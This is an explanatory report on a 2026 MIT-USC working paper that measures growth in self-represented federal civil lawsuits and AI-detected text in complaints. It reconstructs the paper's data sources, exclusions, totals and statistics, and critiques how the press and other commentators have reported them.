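# How the MIT-USC study measured AI-generated text in federal lawsuit complaints

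## What did the study measure, and who carried it out?

Anand Shah and Joshua Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) is a working paper about people who go to US federal court without a lawyer and whether generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request) is increasing their number. Shah is a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Levy at the University of Southern California (USC). They report that the yearly number of cases with a self-represented party has nearly doubled from its long-run average, and that about one in five recent complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, contains text that a commercial detector classifies as AI-generated.

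The two findings rest on different data. The near-doubling comes from administrative records of about 4.5 million cases. The one-in-five figure comes from a test of 1,600 complaints, specifically the 200 from early 2026. Nobody could have run a detector on the 4.5 million cases using these records, because they contain dates, codes and outcomes but not the text of the complaints. Press accounts make this difference easy to miss. The Decoder's May 2026 news story, *The AI justice gap solution*, gives the near-doubling in its first sentence and the one-in-five figure in its second, but doesn't give the sample size until many paragraphs later.

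### Federal civil cases and people without lawyers

In a civil case, a plaintiff asks a court for a remedy against a defendant, usually money or an order to do something or stop doing it. Over 90% of civil litigation in the United States takes place in state and local courts. The 94 federal trial courts, called district courts, can hear only certain disputes. Shah and Levy describe two kinds. "Federal question" cases involve federal law, as when a worker sues an employer under a federal discrimination statute. "Diversity" cases are between parties from different states, with more than $75,000 in dispute. Someone who wants to sue a next-door neighbor over a fence will normally have to go to state court.

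A plaintiff starts a case by filing a complaint, which must explain why the court has jurisdiction (the power to hear the dispute), set out the facts, name the legal claim and ask for a remedy. Federal courts are stricter about the facts than most state courts. Under "notice pleading", the usual state rule, the plaintiff only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about. In federal court, the facts must make the claim plausible, and a judge may have to rule on that before the parties exchange any evidence. Many cases end at this stage because the judge grants the defendant's motion to dismiss.

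The court keeps a running log of each case, called a docket. Each docket entry records one filing, order, hearing or notice. The complaint is almost always entry number 1. The public can read federal dockets for a fee through PACER, the courts' electronic access system.

A party who appears without a lawyer appears *pro se*, Latin for "for oneself", and a pro se case has at least one such party. The right to appear pro se dates from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which became law one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights.

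The right is hard to use in practice. Filing a federal case costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts. According to *GPT, Esquire*, an article on Georgetown Law's website, courts expect self-represented litigants to follow the same rules as licensed attorneys. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), judges have had to read pro se filings charitably, and they often overlook technical defects. But a charitable reading cannot supply a missing fact or give a court jurisdiction it lacks. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found self-represented litigants do worse than represented ones, even within the same court and type of case.

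One recent case shows the obstacles and how far AI changes them. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. His first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it in under a month because it had no jurisdiction over the dispute. Three months after the dismissal, Sauve filed a second complaint, which he had produced with ChatGPT and Claude. It was neatly typed and came with 50 additional filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of supposedly helpful precedents. Court staff had to catalog every filing before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling.

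Shah and Levy set out to count litigants like Sauve, but he is not typical of pro se litigants in federal court. Most pro se cases there come from prisoners challenging their convictions or living conditions, as TechSpot notes. Shah and Levy exclude prisoner cases on the ground that prisoners file under different rules and respond to different incentives. Their percentages therefore look low next to other published figures. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* puts the pro se share of new federal civil suits and appeals at about one third, while Shah and Levy's long-run figure for non-prisoner cases in the district courts is about 11%.

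### The three measurements

That 11% barely changed for two decades, which Shah and Levy think is because representing yourself is hard. In an interview for 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy said that the number of potential complaints stays much the same over time, but AI makes it easier to take one to court. If so, more people should be filing, and AI-written text should appear in their filings. Easier drafting might also mean more paperwork in each case. Shah and Levy looked for each of these effects in a different dataset.

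| Question | Data | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who files? | The C-13 table, a yearly count of filings from the Administrative Office of the US Courts, and the Integrated Database (IDB), the Federal Judicial Center's case-by-case record | About 4.5 million non-prisoner cases, from fiscal year 2005 on |
| What happens inside cases? | Docket entries from PACER, matched to cases in the IDB | 46 million entries; the results cover 54 of the 94 district courts |
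| What is in the complaints? | Complaints from the RECAP archive, a free collection of PACER documents, run through the detector Pangram | 1,600 complaints, 200 for each calendar year from 2019 to 2026 |

The claim about the near-doubling is based on the filing counts. Courts produce these records for their own purposes, and for each case the IDB lists the district, the filing date, the type of dispute and which side, if any, lacked a lawyer. Shah and Levy can use the records to show that the pro se share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025 (the twelve months to 30 September 2025), and in which kinds of cases it grew. The records don't include how anyone wrote a complaint, so with the filing counts alone, Shah and Levy can only infer AI's role from the timing of the increase and the types of cases that increased.

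Docket entries are a rough gauge of how much work a case makes for a court, since a one-line notice and a hundred-page motion each count once. In the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before ChatGPT. The rise came partly from a larger number of cases and partly from more entries per pro se case, which went from 16.9 to 23.3, an increase of 38%. Entries per case also rose 23% where the parties have lawyers, and Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers may also be using AI to draft. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah said the new cases are "heavier", with more motions and "maybe" more pages, but the paper has no page counts.

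The researchers used the IDB again to check how long cases lasted and how they ended, and found little change. Pro se cases from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 closed within 180 days about as often as those from 2015 to 2019. Among the pro se cases that closed within 180 days and had a classifiable outcome, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after, and self-represented parties won fewer than 1% in both periods. The evidence that courts face a heavier load is therefore the increase in cases and in entries per case, and so far does not include slower cases.

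The filing counts and docket entries cannot establish whether AI is involved. Shah and Levy acknowledge that a demographic shift or a change in legal-aid funding could in principle produce the same patterns, so they added the detector test. The detector, Pangram, flagged 18.0% of the complaints from early 2026, which headline writers round to one in five. A flag means that the software classified some of the text as AI-generated, but it does not prove that anyone used AI.

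The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and people without lawyers, which many readers have missed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a sharp critique of the paper, describes all 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants. Law360 presents the test as evidence that a growing share of pro se filings contains AI text. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) more accurately describes the sample as "randomly sampled court documents". Shah and Levy give no figure for pro se complaints alone, because the archive holds so few that they would be hard to test separately. They also did not use the detector to sort the cases in the administrative records, so the study does not show how many of the additional pro se cases began with an AI-drafted complaint.

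### Authors, funding and versions

Both authors are economists in training. Levy was a third-year PhD student in economics at USC when USC Dornsife published *USC Grad Student Cited in the New York Times*, a notice congratulating him on the coverage. Shah studies the economics of AI at MIT's Sloan business school, where his advisers include the economists Parag Pathak and John Horton. His profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Anand Shah*, credits him with the first large-scale evidence of generative-AI use by self-represented litigants in federal courts. That claims somewhat more than he and Levy measured, given who wrote the complaints in their sample.

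On the title page, Shah and Levy thank MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy "for support" and Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, "for access". They give no amounts and do not say whether Pangram waived its usual charges. Pangram has an obvious interest in publicity for the study, whose 18% figure depends on its detector, but nothing in the paper suggests that the company helped choose the complaints or analyze the results. Shah and Levy also thank Brian Jabarian for helpful discussion. Jabarian and Alex Imas wrote the 2025 evaluation of AI-text detectors from which Shah and Levy take Pangram's error rates. Such thanks are routine in economics, and the overlap matters mainly because the paper cites no other evaluation of the detector.

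Shah and Levy dated the paper 20 March 2026 on SSRN, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The law professor Eugene Volokh posted the abstract on his blog on 28 April, in *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* (2026), and labeled the paper "in draft". The Financial Times had also cited it by 25 May, when the New York Times published "Artificial Intelligence Floods Court Dockets with Home-Brewed Lawsuits". Two days later Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) called it "a new study", and Reuters reported on it the same month. Because of this coverage, many people think the study came out in May. The Washington Post, NPR and the Economist have also covered it.

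The study is still a working paper, with some inconsistencies and unfinished parts. The abstract gives the number of cases as more than 4.5 million, while the introduction gives it as roughly 4.6 million. The authors mention an analysis of repeat filers that they had finished but left out, and they promise a more precise result "in the coming month". They have also edited the text without changing its date. The 56-page copy on Shah's website is still dated March 2026, but one of its footnotes links to a Reuters article of 7 April.

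The figures appear not to have changed. The abstract on Shah's website has the same numbers as the one on SSRN, and Law360 was still reporting the March results in August 2026. The one addition is in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), also from August, which lists 29,323 pro se filings "so far in 2026 (as of May)" alongside the study's yearly counts. That number is not in the March paper, whose yearly counts stop at fiscal year 2025. eDiscovery Today took it from an article by Angela Delvecchio on Project Counsel Media and does not specify whether "2026" means the calendar year or the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The count would imply about 44,000 filings a year if it covers the eight months of the fiscal year through May, or about 70,000 if it covers only the five months from January.

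## How were 4.5 million cases and 46 million docket entries put together?

Apart from the detector test, the study uses only records that federal courts keep for their own administration. Shah and Levy combined the C-13 table, the IDB and PACER dockets. These three collections cover different sets of cases, so the paper gives totals of 4.5, 4.6 and 3.7 million.

### The three sources

The C-13 table is the simplest, with one row per district for each fiscal year (FY). For FY2025, *Table C-13* on the judiciary's website, U.S. Courts, shows 303,563 civil cases, including 53,781 prisoner petitions. Of the other 249,782 cases, 41,788 were pro se. The table omits the kind of dispute, which side lacked a lawyer and how each case ended. It is also slow to appear, and in mid-November 2026 the site listed quarterly civil tables up to June 2026 but no C-13 for FY2026.

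The IDB is much more detailed. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Integrated Database (IDB)* page, the center builds it from data that the courts routinely send to the Administrative Office. The C-13 table also comes from that office, so the two sources are not independent. If they agree, the researchers probably processed the data correctly, but a clerk's coding error could appear in both.

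The Federal Judicial Center's *Federal Court Cases* explains that court offices supply information when a case begins and again when it ends. The record of a pending case has only the filing information. Shah and Levy merged the yearly files from FY2005 to FY2025 and removed duplicates so that each case appears once. Each record has a Nature of Suit code for the kind of dispute. Once the case has ended, the record also has the termination date and codes for how the case ended and who won.

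The database goes back to 1970, and its coding has changed over the years. The largest changes came in 1979 and 1987, according to *Federal Court Cases* (Schlanger, 2015), a codebook for a merged version of the court data. Both dates fall long before the study's first year. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, warns in *Facts about FJC's Integrated Database* that many fields are truncated. It also warns that the judge fields are blank under a policy of the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, so nobody can use the public IDB to compare judges. The center receives new data about two months after each quarter ends, so a paper from March 2026 with data to 31 December 2025 was about as up to date as it could be.

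Other researchers have used the IDB to study the same question. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, analyzed about 2.8 million filings from FY2008 to FY2025 and found that the share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after. *The New Pro Se* (2026), apparently a later version of the same work, covers the same number of filings. These percentages are close to Shah and Levy's 11% and 16.8% partly by coincidence. Cohen-Sasson counts only plaintiffs and compares two periods, while Shah and Levy's 16.8% counts both sides and covers a single year.

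The PACER data consist of metadata for 46 million docket entries, which let the researchers count the entries in a case and sort them by date, but not read the documents. Free Law Project notes that the docket number links an IDB record to its PACER docket. Shah and Levy matched 99.8% of cases in the 54 districts that provide a full PACER feed. This part of the study excludes the other 40 districts. Shah and Levy say in one place that the 54 districts account for about 80% of non-prisoner pro se filings, and in another that they account for about 80% of all non-prisoner civil cases. Both may be true, but the paper has no table of the districts to check this against.

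The docket data also has a gap in the last quarter of 2024, mostly in cases where the parties had lawyers. The gap causes a dip in the charts of docket activity but doesn't affect the counts of filings or the outcomes, which come from the other sources.

### Which cases the researchers left out

Shah and Levy removed prisoner petitions and organized mass litigation from the case counts. Prisoner petitions are easy to remove because the C-13 table lists them in separate columns, but mass litigation is harder to remove.

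When thousands of people sue over the same product, a panel of judges can send their cases to a single judge for pretrial work, which is called multidistrict litigation (MDL). In the IDB, the researchers could drop individual cases that had an MDL flag or an MDL-related origin code. The C-13 table has only district totals, so they dropped the entire Northern District of Florida.

The Northern District of Florida had become the center of a very large MDL. In April 2019 the panel sent veterans' suits over allegedly defective 3M earplugs to Judge M. Casey Rodgers there. TRAC, a research group that compiles court records, reported in *COVID-19 Has Not Stemmed Flow of New Federal Civil Litigation* that veterans filed 373 of these suits in October 2019 and 7,557 in January 2020. For FY2020, U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* shows 196,394 non-prisoner pro se filings in the district, over nine times as many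 as in the rest of the country combined.

Shah and Levy mention only FY2020 in their footnote on this, which makes the exclusion look like a repair to one bad year. The yearly tables show that it matters until FY2024. Subtracting Northern Florida from the official totals reproduces the paper's counts for FY2023 to FY2025 exactly, as well as its 11.6% share for FY2022:

| Fiscal year | Non-prisoner pro se filings, all districts | Northern Florida | All other districts | Pro se share with Northern Florida | Pro se share without it |
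| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 217,672 | 196,394 | 21,278 | 52.5% | 10.1% |
| 2021 | 102,605 | 81,673 | 20,932 | 34.6% | 9.9% |
| 2022 | 31,515 | 9,193 | 22,322 | 13.8% | 11.6% |
| 2023 | 39,408 | 12,038 | 27,370 | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 54,675 | 23,197 | 31,478 | 22.6% | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,788 | 298 | 41,490 | 16.7% | 16.8% |

In the official tables, pro se filings fell by 24% nationally in FY2025, but they rose by 32% if Northern Florida is excluded. The upward trend therefore depends on that exclusion, which I think most analysts would also make.

 

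The earplug suits are the reason to drop the district. TRAC's *Civil Filings for October 2021* still named them as the main driver of national filing trends, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) attributed part of a 26% drop in civil filings between 2023 and 2024 to a decline in these suits. The district had only 298 non-prisoner pro se filings in FY2025, so dropping it removes few such cases.

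The C-13 figures still include mass litigation in other districts, and most of it involves lawyers, so it can distort the pro se share even when the pro se count is sound. Between FY2022 and FY2023, pro se filings outside Northern Florida rose by 23%, but their share of filings fell from 11.6% to 11.4% because represented filings grew even faster. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* for FY2022 lists 170,018 represented filings outside Northern Florida, and the FY2023 table lists 213,506. Three districts (New Jersey, Southern Florida and Northern Illinois) account for 80% of that increase. Sudden jumps in a few districts look like mass litigation, though this can't be confirmed from the table. If represented filings in those three districts had stayed at their FY2022 level, the pro se share in FY2023 would have been about 13.3%. The yearly counts are therefore a safer guide to the trend than the yearly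 shares.

### Did immigration detainees slip through?

Shah and Levy say they exclude cases under section 2241 of Title 28 of the US Code. People in custody, including immigration detainees, use this general habeas corpus statute to challenge their detention. Yet the paper's list of 86 "non-prisoner" suit codes includes code 463, "Habeas Corpus – Alien Detainee". Code 463 has the second-highest pre-AI pro se share on the list, at 54.7%.

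The list gives 9,591 detainee cases. The appendix describes the list's case numbers as annual averages, but they add up to about 1.4 million, several times a normal year's filings. They are almost certainly totals for FY2015 to FY2022, which would mean about 1,200 detainee cases a year.

The layout of a court form may explain the slip. In December 2007 the Administrative Office added three suit codes under the heading "Immigration" on the cover sheet filed with a new case, according to the U.S. District Court, Northern District of Ohio's *Revised Civil Cover Sheet with New Nature of Suit Codes*. A researcher who removed only the codes under "Prisoner Petitions" would have kept the detainee cases.

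Official data show that detainee habeas cases don't affect the headline 16.8% share. U.S. Courts' *Table C-3*, which breaks filings down by type of suit, lists 2,305 of these cases for FY2025 among the prisoner petitions. The prisoner columns in that table add up to 53,781, exactly the prisoner total in Table C-13. The 16.8% share comes from Table C-13's non-prisoner columns, so it excludes these cases.

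The IDB results could include detainee cases, but the effect on FY2025 would be small. The paper's IDB series has 44,144 pro se cases for that year, and detainees would make up about 5% of them even if none had a lawyer. Comparable figures are at hand for only two years, and they show little change. U.S. Courts' *Table C-3* lists 2,261 detainee cases for FY2020, 44 fewer than in FY2025. The comparison does not cover October to December 2025, which the researchers' IDB data also include.

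### How the totals fit together

Shah and Levy do not explain how they arrived at 4.5 or 4.6 million cases, but their other figures allow a reconstruction. They report that total filings in FY2025 were about 31,170 above the FY2005 to FY2022 average. The C-13 table has 247,380 non-prisoner filings outside Northern Florida for FY2025, so the earlier average must have been about 216,210. Eighteen years at that average come to 3.89 million filings, and FY2023 to FY2025 add 705,421, for a total of just under 4.6 million.

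That number fits both the abstract's "more than 4.5 million" and the introduction's "roughly 4.6 million". It is an inference, and the dates don't quite match, because the paper gives the period as FY2005 to FY2026 but its C-13 counts stop at FY2025. The IDB data run to December 2025, the end of the first quarter of FY2026, so the researchers may have taken the total from the C-13 counts and the dates from the IDB.

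The 3.7 million figure is the IDB sample, which charts in the appendix show as 3,724,561 cases. The paper does not explain the difference of roughly 870,000 cases between this and the larger total. MDL cases probably make up much of it, because the researchers could remove them individually from the IDB. The FY2025 figures also suggest this. The IDB series implies about 221,600 cases for the year, about 26,000 fewer than the C-13 table. That year, U.S. Courts recorded 23,166 private "other personal injury" suits in New Jersey and South Carolina alone, 40% of the national total for that category.

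The 46 million docket entries come from only some of the 4.5 million cases. They cover only the 54 districts, and the only docket-activity baseline that Shah and Levy date precisely begins in 2017.

### Correcting for unfinished cases

The researchers' data end on 31 December 2025, when many recent cases were still open. Ignoring this would make recent cases look shorter than they are.

Shah and Levy illustrate the problem with an imaginary court in which half the cases take 6 months and half take 18. Cases filed in 2015 have all ended and lasted 12 months on average. Of the cases filed in January 2025, only the 6-month ones have ended by December. An analyst who averages the finished cases will get 6 months and conclude that the court now works twice as fast, although nothing has changed. Statisticians call this right-censoring. It would also distort measures of docket activity, since a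 case that ends quickly has less time to accumulate entries.

The solution is to give every case the same amount of time. For each case, let R be the number of days from filing to 31 December 2025, and T the number of days the case lasted. The researchers choose a window of W days and keep only cases with R of at least W. They then calculate the share of those cases that ended within t days, which they call the completion function:

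G(t; W) = (number of cases with R ≥ W and T ≤ t) ÷ (number of cases with R ≥ W), for t between 0 and W

In the imaginary court, with a 180-day window and 6 months treated as 180 days, the function gives 50% for both the 2015 cases and the January 2025 cases, so the false speed-up disappears.

A longer window captures slower cases but excludes more recent ones. A 365-day window would exclude all cases from 2025, where AI should matter most. Shah and Levy used 180 days for their main results, which keeps cases filed up to 4 July 2025 and makes the second quarter of 2025 the last complete quarter. They also ran shorter and longer windows as a check.

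The method works only if the denominator includes cases that are still open. The paper is confusing on this point because Shah and Levy describe the 3.7 million cases as having valid termination dates. Taken literally, that would exclude open cases, and the January 2025 cases in the example would show a completion rate of 100%. Other details suggest that the researchers kept open cases. The appendix charts are labeled "all filings", and the IDB series has more pro se cases for FY2025 than the C-13 table does, which would be hard to explain if the researchers had discarded every case still open in December.

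For outcomes, the researchers apply the same 180-day window and include only cases that ended within it, so the outcome figures describe quick cases. Before ChatGPT, about 2,000 pro se cases per quarter ended within the window with an outcome the researchers could classify. That is roughly a third of the approximately 6,300 new pro se cases per quarter that the IDB series implies for FY2015 to FY2022.

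### What the docket entries showed

The table compares the second quarter of 2025 with the average before ChatGPT, counting docket entries in the first 180 days of a case. Shah and Levy call a type of suit "simple" if self-representation was relatively common in it before ChatGPT, as in civil rights, and "complex" if it was relatively rare, as in patents.

| Docket entries | Before ChatGPT | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
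| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per pro se case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Per represented case | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Per simple pro se case | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Per complex pro se case | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Per court, simple pro se cases | 802 | 2,234 | +179% |
| Per court, complex pro se cases | 227 | 413 | +82% |

Pro se cases used to generate fewer docket entries than represented ones and now generate slightly more. Pro se entries per court rose 158%, or by a factor of 2.58. Shah and Levy don't separate the effect of more cases from that of busier dockets, but their figures allow an estimate. Entries per pro se case grew by a factor of 1.38, and dividing 2.58 by 1.38 gives 1.87, or about 87% more pro se cases per court.

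The additional cases alone would have raised the total number of entries by 87%, and the increase in entries per case alone would have raised it by 38%. The remaining 33 percentage points arise because the additional cases also have more entries each. In proportional terms, about two thirds of the growth comes from the number of cases and one third from entries per case.

By the same calculation, simple pro se cases per court rose by about 88% and complex ones by about 80%, though simple cases accounted for roughly 43 of every 53 additional cases. Shah and Levy describe the rise in self-representation as essentially absent from complex categories. They base that description on the pro se share of filings, and it fits these counts poorly.

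The 158% increase is also for a single quarter, the latest and highest. The increase averaged 64% from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. Shah and Levy say the effects did not begin until 2025, probably because people took time to adopt the technology.

A change in how clerks record cases could also raise the count without more work by the parties. The paper doesn't say whether all 54 districts provided full feeds throughout the period. A general change in record-keeping should have affected the complex pro se cases too, but their entries per case hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

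### How long cases lasted and how they ended

Case durations were stable except during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the share of pro se cases that ended within 180 days dipped until about mid-2021. Shah and Levy found the same general pattern with windows of 90 and 365 days, and in represented cases.

The number of cases that ended quickly roughly doubled, in line with the number of cases. Settlements rose from about 390 per quarter to over 900, and dismissals by a judge from about 1,200 to over 2,500. The mix of outcomes changed less. The share of dismissals rose by three percentage points, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% of classified outcomes, and clear losses for the self-represented party fell from 19% to 13%. In Law360, Levy called a pro se win "very, very, very rare" and said it was unclear whether people were getting more access to justice in a substantive sense.

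Shah and Levy read these figures as evidence that case quality has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law's critique cites the fall in losses and the rise in settlements, and argues that better outcomes would make it harder to describe self-represented litigants as a burden. But half of the six-point fall in losses corresponds to a rise in dismissals, which rarely favor the plaintiff. The rest may partly reflect who the self-represented parties are. In the IDB series, cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer made up about 19% of pro se cases from FY2015 through FY2022, but 9% in FY2025. A defendant without a lawyer can lose by judgment, while a plaintiff with a weak case is more likely to face dismissal, so this shift alone could reduce the share of recorded losses.

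## How did the researchers identify self-represented cases, and how many did they count?

Nobody read the filings to decide which cases were pro se. Courts record whether each side has a lawyer, and Shah and Levy relied on those records. In the IDB the information is in a field called PROSE, which has four values, defined in Schlanger's codebook:

| PROSE code | Any plaintiff without a lawyer? | Any defendant without a lawyer? |
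| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

A pro se case is any case coded 1, 2 or 3.

### How good is the code?

The code depends on data entry in 94 courts. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Civil Statistical Reporting Guide* (1999), a manual for court staff, the clerk of each district court is responsible for the accuracy of the court's data and must report newly opened and closed cases every month. Congress uses the data to set the judiciary's budget and decide where new judges are needed, so courts have a reason to count cases carefully, though not necessarily to get every field right.

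Schlanger calls three other fields, which identify the statute behind a case, "very error-ridden", but gives no such warning about PROSE. But the PROSE code is missing from 282,358 (6%) of the about 4.7 million records from 1996 onward in Schlanger's merged file, which ends in 2012. The file also has 274,365 pending cases, so most of the blanks may be cases that had not ended yet. Shah and Levy list only the codes 0 to 3 and don't explain how they handled blanks.

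The paper gives the IDB's pro se counts for Vermont, which is a single district, so we can check there whether blank codes or missing pending cases matter. The IDB has 307 cases for FY2023, 1,121 for FY2024 and 1,018 for FY2025. The C-13 tables from U.S. Courts have 305, 1,122 and 1,019. If either problem were serious, the IDB's count for FY2025 should have fallen well short. The two sources never differ by more than two cases, though one small district can't show that the other 93 match as closely.

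### What the code misses

PROSE records whether the parties had lawyers when the case was filed. Someone who sues without a lawyer and hires one two months later still counts as pro se, and someone whose lawyer quits halfway through counts as represented. The Court Statistics Project's *New Definitions and Counting Rules For Cases with SRLs* (self-represented litigants) instead calls for state courts to count a case when it ends, and to include it if any party was self-represented at any point. A state and a federal court with identical cases could therefore report different pro se rates.

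The code for self-representation is set at filing, but defendants normally appear in a case only after the plaintiff has sued. Neither the codebook nor the paper explains when clerks record a defendant's status. If clerks add it later, the counts of self-represented defendants for the most recent cases could be too low.

The code also doesn't show how many people lacked a lawyer. A case with ten plaintiffs gets a 1 whether one of them is self-represented or all ten are.

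Researchers also can't use PROSE to find out who wrote the complaint. A lawyer can draft or edit a document that the litigant then files alone, which is called ghostwriting. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit post from December 2024 with instructions for suing US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) over a delayed application. The poster had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition, and the next step was to pay a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review and polish it. Anyone who follows these instructions will be pro se in the court's records, even though a lawyer worked on the petition.

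Such suits account for nearly all of the growth in Vermont, which had only about 45 pro se cases a year before 2022. Applicants favored the court there because it was small and had a fast docket. The number who paid for a lawyer's review is unknown.

If people's habits stayed the same, these gaps affect the measured level of self-representation more than the trend. But if pro se plaintiffs now hire lawyers partway through a case more often than they used to, or get more behind-the-scenes help, the counts overstate the growth in people litigating entirely on their own.

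### The yearly counts and shares

The headline figures come from the C-13 table, excluding Northern Florida. Pro se filings averaged 23,210 a year from FY2005 to FY2022, about 11% of the total. The table below compares the C-13 figures with the IDB's pro se share. The average for represented filings, about 193,000, is calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Fiscal year | Pro se filings (C-13) | Represented filings (C-13) | Pro se share (C-13) | Pro se share (IDB) | Gap in percentage points |
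| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 193,000 | about 11% | | |
| 2022 | 22,322 | 170,018 | 11.6% | 14.1% | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 213,506 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 185,687 | 14.5% | 17.1% | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 205,890 | 16.8% | 19.9% | 3.2 |

The pro se count for FY2025 does not depend on a few unusual districts. Northern Georgia had the largest increase over FY2024, with 550 more pro se filings, or about 5% of the national increase of 10,012, according to the FY2024 and FY2025 editions of U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (Table C-13).

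Both series rise, but the IDB share is always higher. Shah and Levy don't explain the gap. Comparing the 11% from one series with the 19.9% from the other gives a much larger rise than either series shows.

Most of the gap comes from the difference in total cases. For FY2025, the IDB series has 44,144 pro se cases out of about 221,600, while the C-13 table has 41,490 out of 247,380. Dividing the IDB's pro se cases by the C-13 total gives 17.8%. So the extra pro se cases in the IDB raise the share by about one percentage point, and its smaller total raises it by about two more.

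The total is smaller, probably because the IDB series excludes more mass litigation, which is mostly filed by lawyers. The yearly figures fit this explanation well. The gap between the series is widest in FY2023, when represented filings in the C-13 table were highest, and narrowest in FY2022, when they were lowest. The IDB share also rose in FY2023, when the C-13 share dipped.

Two groups of cases can also explain part of the difference in pro se counts. The IDB series includes Northern Florida's 298 pro se filings and apparently the detainee habeas cases, of which U.S. Courts recorded 2,305. If 54.7% of those detainees had no lawyer, the same share as before ChatGPT, the two groups would account for about 1,560 of the 2,654 additional cases. The source of the other 1,100 or so is unclear.

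The IDB is arguably the better source for the share of ordinary lawsuits that are pro se, because it includes less mass litigation. Shah and Levy report the C-13 figure in their abstract, which is the more cautious choice because it is lower.

Neither share was perfectly steady before ChatGPT. The C-13 share was 9.9% in FY2021, and the IDB share ranged from 12.5% to 14.1% between FY2019 and FY2022. According to Georgetown Law's critique, the study's own data show a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012.

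### Plaintiffs account for the whole increase

Shah and Levy used the PROSE codes to split the IDB counts by side:

| Who lacked a lawyer | Yearly average, FY2015–FY2022 | FY2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff only | 19,705 | 39,167 | +99% |
| Defendant only | 4,650 | 3,896 | −16% |
| Both sides | 775 | 1,081 | +39% |
| All pro se cases | 25,130 | 44,144 | +76% |

Plaintiff-only cases rose by 19,462 and cases where both sides lacked a lawyer rose slightly, but defendant-only cases fell, so the total rose by 19,014.

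This matters because a plaintiff who can't afford a lawyer can decide not to sue, while a defendant is already in court and can only choose between hiring a lawyer and going without one. A tool that makes complaints easier to write should therefore bring in more plaintiffs, and the increase is among plaintiffs.

The split also weakens one of Georgetown Law's alternative explanations, which is that household debt is rising and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Those people would be defendants, and cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became less common. Even if clerks haven't yet recorded some recent defendants, late entries could hardly explain an increase of more than 19,000 plaintiff-only cases. Financial hardship could still produce more plaintiffs, such as people who sue a lender or an employer and can't afford a lawyer.

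### Did self-represented lawsuits "nearly double"?

The Decoder reported that lawsuits filed without a lawyer had "nearly doubled since ChatGPT went mainstream". Whether that is right depends on what is counted:

| Measure | Before | FY2025 | FY2025 as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff-only pro se cases (IDB) | 19,705 | 39,167 | 1.99 |
| All pro se cases (C-13) | 23,210 | 41,490 | 1.79 |
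| All pro se cases (IDB) | 25,130 | 44,144 | 1.76 |
| Pro se share of filings (C-13) | about 11% | 16.8% | about 1.5 |

The phrase is accurate for lawsuits filed by self-represented plaintiffs, which The Decoder seems to mean. All pro se cases, including those where only the defendant lacked a lawyer, rose by 79%, so for them the phrase is a generous rounding. Shah and Levy call that increase "almost double".

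These multiples use averages over many years as the baseline. The C-13 count was slightly below average in FY2022, the last full fiscal year before ChatGPT's release, so its growth is larger when measured against that year alone, a factor of 1.86.

The share of pro se cases grew less than their number because total filings also grew. For example, if a court goes from 11 pro se cases out of 100 to 20 out of 120, its pro se cases rise by 82%, but their share rises by only about half, from 11% to 16.7%. The national figures follow a similar pattern.

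Georgetown Law's critique understates the increase in self-represented filings by describing it as a "6% jump." The self-represented share rose by about six percentage points, from 11% to 16.8%, and the number of self-represented filings rose by 79%.

### Where the 59% comes from

Shah and Levy also report that pro se cases account for 59% of the growth in civil filings. In FY2025 there were 31,170 more filings than in an average year from FY2005 to FY2022, an increase of 14.4%. Pro se filings rose from 23,210 to 41,490, which accounts for 18,280 of the additional filings. Represented filings account for the other 12,890.

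The arithmetic is right, but the result is fragile because it depends heavily on the baseline. The same calculation with single years as the starting point gives very different answers:

| Baseline | Growth in all filings to FY2025 | Growth in pro se filings | Pro se part of the growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FY2005–FY2022 average | 31,170 | 18,280 | 59% |
| FY2022 | 55,040 | 19,168 | 35% |
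| FY2023 | 6,504 | 14,120 | 217% |
| FY2024 | 30,215 | 10,012 | 33% |

The 217% figure is possible because represented filings fell between FY2023 and FY2025, so pro se filings grew by more than the total did. The pro se increase is large in every row, and nearly all the instability comes from represented filings.

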